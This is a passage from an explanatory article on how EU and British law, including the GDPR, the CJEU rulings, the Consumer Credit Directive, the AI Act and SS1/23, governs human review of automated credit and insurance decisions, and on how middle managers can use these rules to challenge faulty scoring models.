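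It also set no percentage for "almost all cases", and a percentage would be a poor test anyway. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold, and 30 of them would be good customers. A perfect reviewer would read every file, approve those 30 and refuse the other 970, while a careless reviewer would refuse all 1,000. The score would appear to determine the outcome in 97% of cases with the first reviewer and 100% with the second.

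A bank might respond by encouraging more overrides to show that its staff are independent. If it approves another 100 low-scoring applicants for that reason and 20 default, it loses €60,000, using the earlier figures of €500 earned on a good loan and €5,000 lost on a bad one. A record of how long reviewers spent on each file and what they considered besides the score would be better evidence, and a team manager is well placed to keep it.

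The speed of a decision has already counted against a credit bureau. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person was involved in the rejection. In September 2025 it barred the bureau, KSV1870, from calculating and passing on scores about that customer for automated decisions without consent. An authority would find it much harder to classify decisions at a bank whose reviewers open each file for 40 seconds.

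### What the customer can ask to know

Another customer, in Austria, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to a Vienna court, the information she received suggested that she *was* creditworthy.

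The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so Dun & Bradstreet would have to account for any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described. Neither a mathematical formula nor a long account of every step is enough, because the customer must be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision.

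The judges suggested that a firm might explain how different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the German couple living on severance pay that it would have approved their loan if their income had been €2,900 a month. They would see at once that the system had ignored the €40,000 in their account. But in the British regulator's experiment on credit decisions, participants who saw the exact rule became worse at noticing that it ignored relevant facts. The experiment did not test the kind of explanation the judges proposed, so banks should test that kind on customers before assuming it works better.

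A firm cannot withhold information just by claiming that it is a trade secret. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The customer may still not see it.

This right belongs to customers, but it can help staff. If nobody at the bank can explain a refusal, a credit manager can cite that as a legal risk when asking the vendor to display the model's reasons. Similarly, an official at the European Banking Authority told Insurance Journal that bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how the bank uses AI.

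### Review on request

Since 20 November 2026, the second Consumer Credit Directive has given many borrowers in the EU a right to human review whenever a creditworthiness check *involves* automated processing of personal data. A bank cannot avoid the review by showing that an employee made the original decision or took part in it.

According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, the customer can ask for a clear explanation, state their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The wording reproduced by Lawplayer requires the explanation to cover the logic and risks of the automated processing. Lenders must also use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", according to the European Parliament's summary. An adviser could reasonably argue that these circumstances include a severance payment.

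The directive gives this right only to consumers. A self-employed plumber who wants a loan for a work van is borrowing for business and would have to rely on the GDPR.

EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and were to apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Denmark's parliament approved its law in time for the start date, according to Monthio's *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders*. Austria has a new consumer credit act, which the Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) criticises for its paperwork. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) describes stricter credit checks for German banks from the same start date. Spain was late, and on 2 October Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Brussels had given it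 two more months. The delay matters because a customer generally can't enforce a directive against a private bank until national law contains the right.

It is too early to know how many people will ask for a review. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 consumer applications a month and each review takes half an hour. If 3% of the refused applicants ask, the reviews take 150 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time reviewer can do. If 20% ask, the bank needs about eight reviewers. If a manager has planned for only one, the reviews will be rushed and reviewers will confirm refusals as fast as they can.

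Guillem Izquierdo doubts in *Los derechos del consumidor* that these safeguards will help consumers much. One reason for doubt is that customers have to ask for a review, and the patients with the strongest claims against American health insurers may have been too ill to appeal. Another is that a bank could assign the review to someone like the German front-desk advisers, who can explain a refusal but cannot reverse it.

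### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets standards for AI systems and the people who oversee them, whether or not a customer objects. It classes two financial uses as high-risk: scoring people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit-scoring category.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act |
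|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The decision is solely automated, or a lender draws strongly on an automated score | A credit check involves automated processing | A firm uses a listed high-risk system |
| Main requirement | A legal ground for the decision, and human intervention | Explanation, hearing and review if the customer asks | Oversight by capable people with authority |
| Start for lenders | May 2018 | 20 November 2026, where national law is ready | 2 December 2027 |

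The last deadline was originally August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed it, so banks have another year before these duties apply to them.

Article 14 requires the system's supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

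Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That covers two of the five conditions for a successful challenge, authority and skill, and "support" could well include time. The firm must also suspend the system and alert its supplier if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, which comes close to an escalation route.

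The legal criteria for human review don't mention incentives. An insurer could train its reviewers well and give them written authority to depart from a forecast, yet still discipline those whose cases deviate from it by more than 1%, as UnitedHealth reportedly did. To object, a regulator would have to argue that these reviewers lack real authority.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

A supplier could try to satisfy Article 14 with a pop-up that warns, "You may be relying on this score too much." Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will do no more than warn users, and argue that the Act should be read as requiring measures that work. But many causes of automation bias are outside the supplier's control. The supplier can redesign the screen, but the bank sets the workload, and Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that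 banks share the duty, although the text leaves this open.

Proving a breach is even harder, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is weak evidence about it. In the earlier example, officers get 30% of applications wrong without any advice and 45% wrong when the model's advice is wrong. If the bad advice only adds mistakes, two-thirds of the wrong decisions made after bad advice would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell from a single file whether its decision was one of them.

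An authority could rerun the bank's process as an experiment, but that would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine reviewers' working conditions and the time stamps on their decisions. A bank that allows four seconds per file would struggle to defend itself, regardless of its training materials.

Sometimes people disagree about what the right answer was. In an example the two lawyers borrow from other researchers, a supplier's fairness standard requires an AI to select women for interview at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The AI selects three women out of ten and four men out of ten, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The result is unfair by the supplier's standard, but the overseer has to apply discrimination law, which relies less on fixed percentages. A lending manager who finds a similar gap in loan approvals would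 face the same uncertainty.

The Act also names automation bias but not the opposite error, rejecting correct outputs. Suppliers who worry about automation bias may design screens that encourage people to reject more, and the bank and its customers bear the consequences of wrong rejections. DLA Piper (2022) reported that British regulators warned that year both of staff who accept automated recommendations and of staff who "falsely reject an accurate output".

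Another weakness, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, is that a supplier can decide for itself that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment, even though automation bias may lead people to follow its output anyway. This exemption probably matters less for credit scores than they suggest, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and the Schufa judgment describes scoring as profiling.

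Meeting the AI Act's requirements does not settle whether a human review counts under the GDPR. A bank could appoint a trained, well-informed overseer with full authority and still be making automated decisions if that person follows the score in almost every case.

### Insurers outside the high-risk list

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out car and home insurance and most claims handling. In its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (August 2025), the European insurance supervisor EIOPA explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI that is neither banned nor high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk of each use. A claims manager could cite the opinion when asking for more careful review, but it creates no new legal duties, so a supervisor would have to act under existing insurance law.

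The GDPR gives health claims stronger protection. An insurer may not base a solely automated decision on health data unless the patient explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A European insurer that copied Cigna's system would therefore have a strong reason to put a doctor's name on every denial. The courts would then have to decide whether 1.2 seconds of a doctor's attention counted as human review, and after the Schufa judgment the insurer could not be confident of winning.

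### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

British law addresses the question more directly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

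The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that a reviewer's involvement must be more than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and must weigh it alongside other factors rather than apply it routinely. The Zhejiang lender's officers, who met each applicant for half an hour and changed most of the terms, would easily meet this standard, but the German loan consultants who click for a decision and then explain it would not.

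A human review that doesn't count has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. The Act generally allows firms to make significant decisions automatically, with tighter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell customers about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. So a British bank can openly automate small loans and assign its reviewers to the cases customers dispute, and it has less reason to keep someone in the process just to sign off on decisions.

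The British supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers the models themselves. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and it is the source of the scheme of owners, developers, validators and users described earlier. Under it, these banks should consider treating complex and important decision rules much like models, even if the rules don't meet the definition of a model. A manager who objects to a crude filter therefore has a better argument under SS1/23 than under the American guidance of April 2026, which excludes simple rules.

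Supervisors are still working out how this applies to newer systems. In October 2025 they discussed AI under SS1/23 with chief risk officers and senior model-risk staff from 21 firms, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*.

### A named person at the top

SS1/23 also requires a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its whole approach to model risk. This fits Britain's wider Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can penalise that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

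Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*, stresses that the named person remains accountable however the outcome came about, but finds it less clear how anyone can meet that duty when a system's output varies each time and no human can keep up with it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also thinks the regime does not provide "a full answer" for tools that replace human decisions altogether. But according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England replied in April 2026 that existing rules already cover AI, rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that they were waiting to see what happened.

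The "reasonable steps" requirement could give middle managers some influence. Suppose a credit manager writes to the responsible executive that the score is leading the lender to reject people on parental leave who would repay, and attaches 30 examples. If the executive does nothing and the regulator later finds a breach, investigators will want to discuss that letter first. At U.S. Bank, similar warnings contributed to a former risk officer's fine, but they did not persuade the bank to remove its caps on alerts at the time.

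The regime's basic conduct rules, such as the duty to act with due skill and care, also cover most other employees. So a manager who knows that reviewers are signing files without reading them may bear some of the responsibility.

### Does every decision need a person?

Some officials now doubt that keeping a human in the loop is the right safeguard for generative AI. Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). Three months earlier, firms had told the Bank that the approach was breaking down as these systems spread (Jakubowski, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, 2026).

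The practical case for this view is strong. A lender that makes 20,000 small decisions a day would need about 280 people, each reviewing for six hours a day, to spend five minutes on every decision. A few specialists could instead examine several hundred decisions properly and get the threshold changed. Three partners at the accounting firm Grant Thornton expect people increasingly to oversee the limits and results of AI systems rather than approve individual decisions (*Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?*, International Banker, 2026).

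Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three American law professors, give a different reason for scepticism in *Humans in the Loop*. They argue that regulators often add a person to an automated system "sloppily", in ways that set both up to fail. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators add a human to provide the judgement that software lacks, but forget that the combination has its own problems, such as boredom and deference to the software.

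They also show that the law uses such a person for several purposes besides correcting errors, including giving the authorities somebody to hold responsible. Liability rules and the wish to shield decisions from challenge can both encourage firms to keep a human involved. Under Article 22, a firm benefits if it can say that an employee decided, at least if no regulator looks closely. The employee then takes the blame for a result that the model, the workload and the targets had largely determined. The table applies four of the professors' roles to a bank, but the last two columns are this writer's inference from the cases above.

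| Why the person is there | What the person needs | Could accountability at the top do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| To correct errors | Time, information and power to change the result | Partly, if the same error keeps occurring |
| To treat the customer with dignity | A chance to hear the customer | No |
| To carry responsibility | Real control over the outcome | Yes, and more fairly |
| To slow the process down | Permission to pause a case | Partly, by setting limits on speed |

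The second row contains the best argument against relying on accountability alone. If the lender's system is right 99% of the time, it makes 200 mistakes a day. A senior manager could reasonably be satisfied with that record, but it doesn't help the 200 customers who were judged wrongly. When the credit directive was still a proposal, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2021) recommended that consumers be able to "request and obtain a human assessment" whenever a lender used automated processing to judge them.

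Review on request seems a better compromise than having a person sign off every file. Reviewers can spend their time on customers who have something to add, such as a severance agreement or a letter from a landlord. But some customers won't know they can ask, so the lender also needs to check a random sample of undisputed refusals. The person accountable at the top is the one who can insist on that check.

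### Where this leaves middle managers

These laws can give a team manager better evidence that a model is faulty, but none entitles the manager to have it changed. Suppose 40 refused customers ask for a review in one month and reviewers reverse 18 decisions, 15 of them because the form has no field for severance pay. The manager can then report a specific fault, cite the law that led to its discovery, and point out that the bank is probably refusing others who never asked for a review.

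The manager still has to be willing to send the report. In the late 2010s the Banking Standards Board, which British banks set up after the financial crisis, surveyed tens of thousands of bank employees a year. A substantial minority said they would worry about the consequences for themselves if they raised a concern. The question covered every kind of concern, from bullying to fraud, so the answers can't show how many people keep quiet about a faulty score. Managers may feel safer doubting a model than accusing a colleague, but they may also feel more foolish if the people who built the model know far more statistics.

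Many concerns can be lost when they have to pass through several people, even if each person is only slightly reluctant to pass them on. If an officer, a team manager and a head of department each pass on three concerns in four, only about 42% reach the committee that can change the threshold. The executive accountable for the model will never hear of the rest. A direct route from team managers to the model's validators would remove at least one of those steps, and a dated log of concerns and replies would show where the remaining concerns were dropped.
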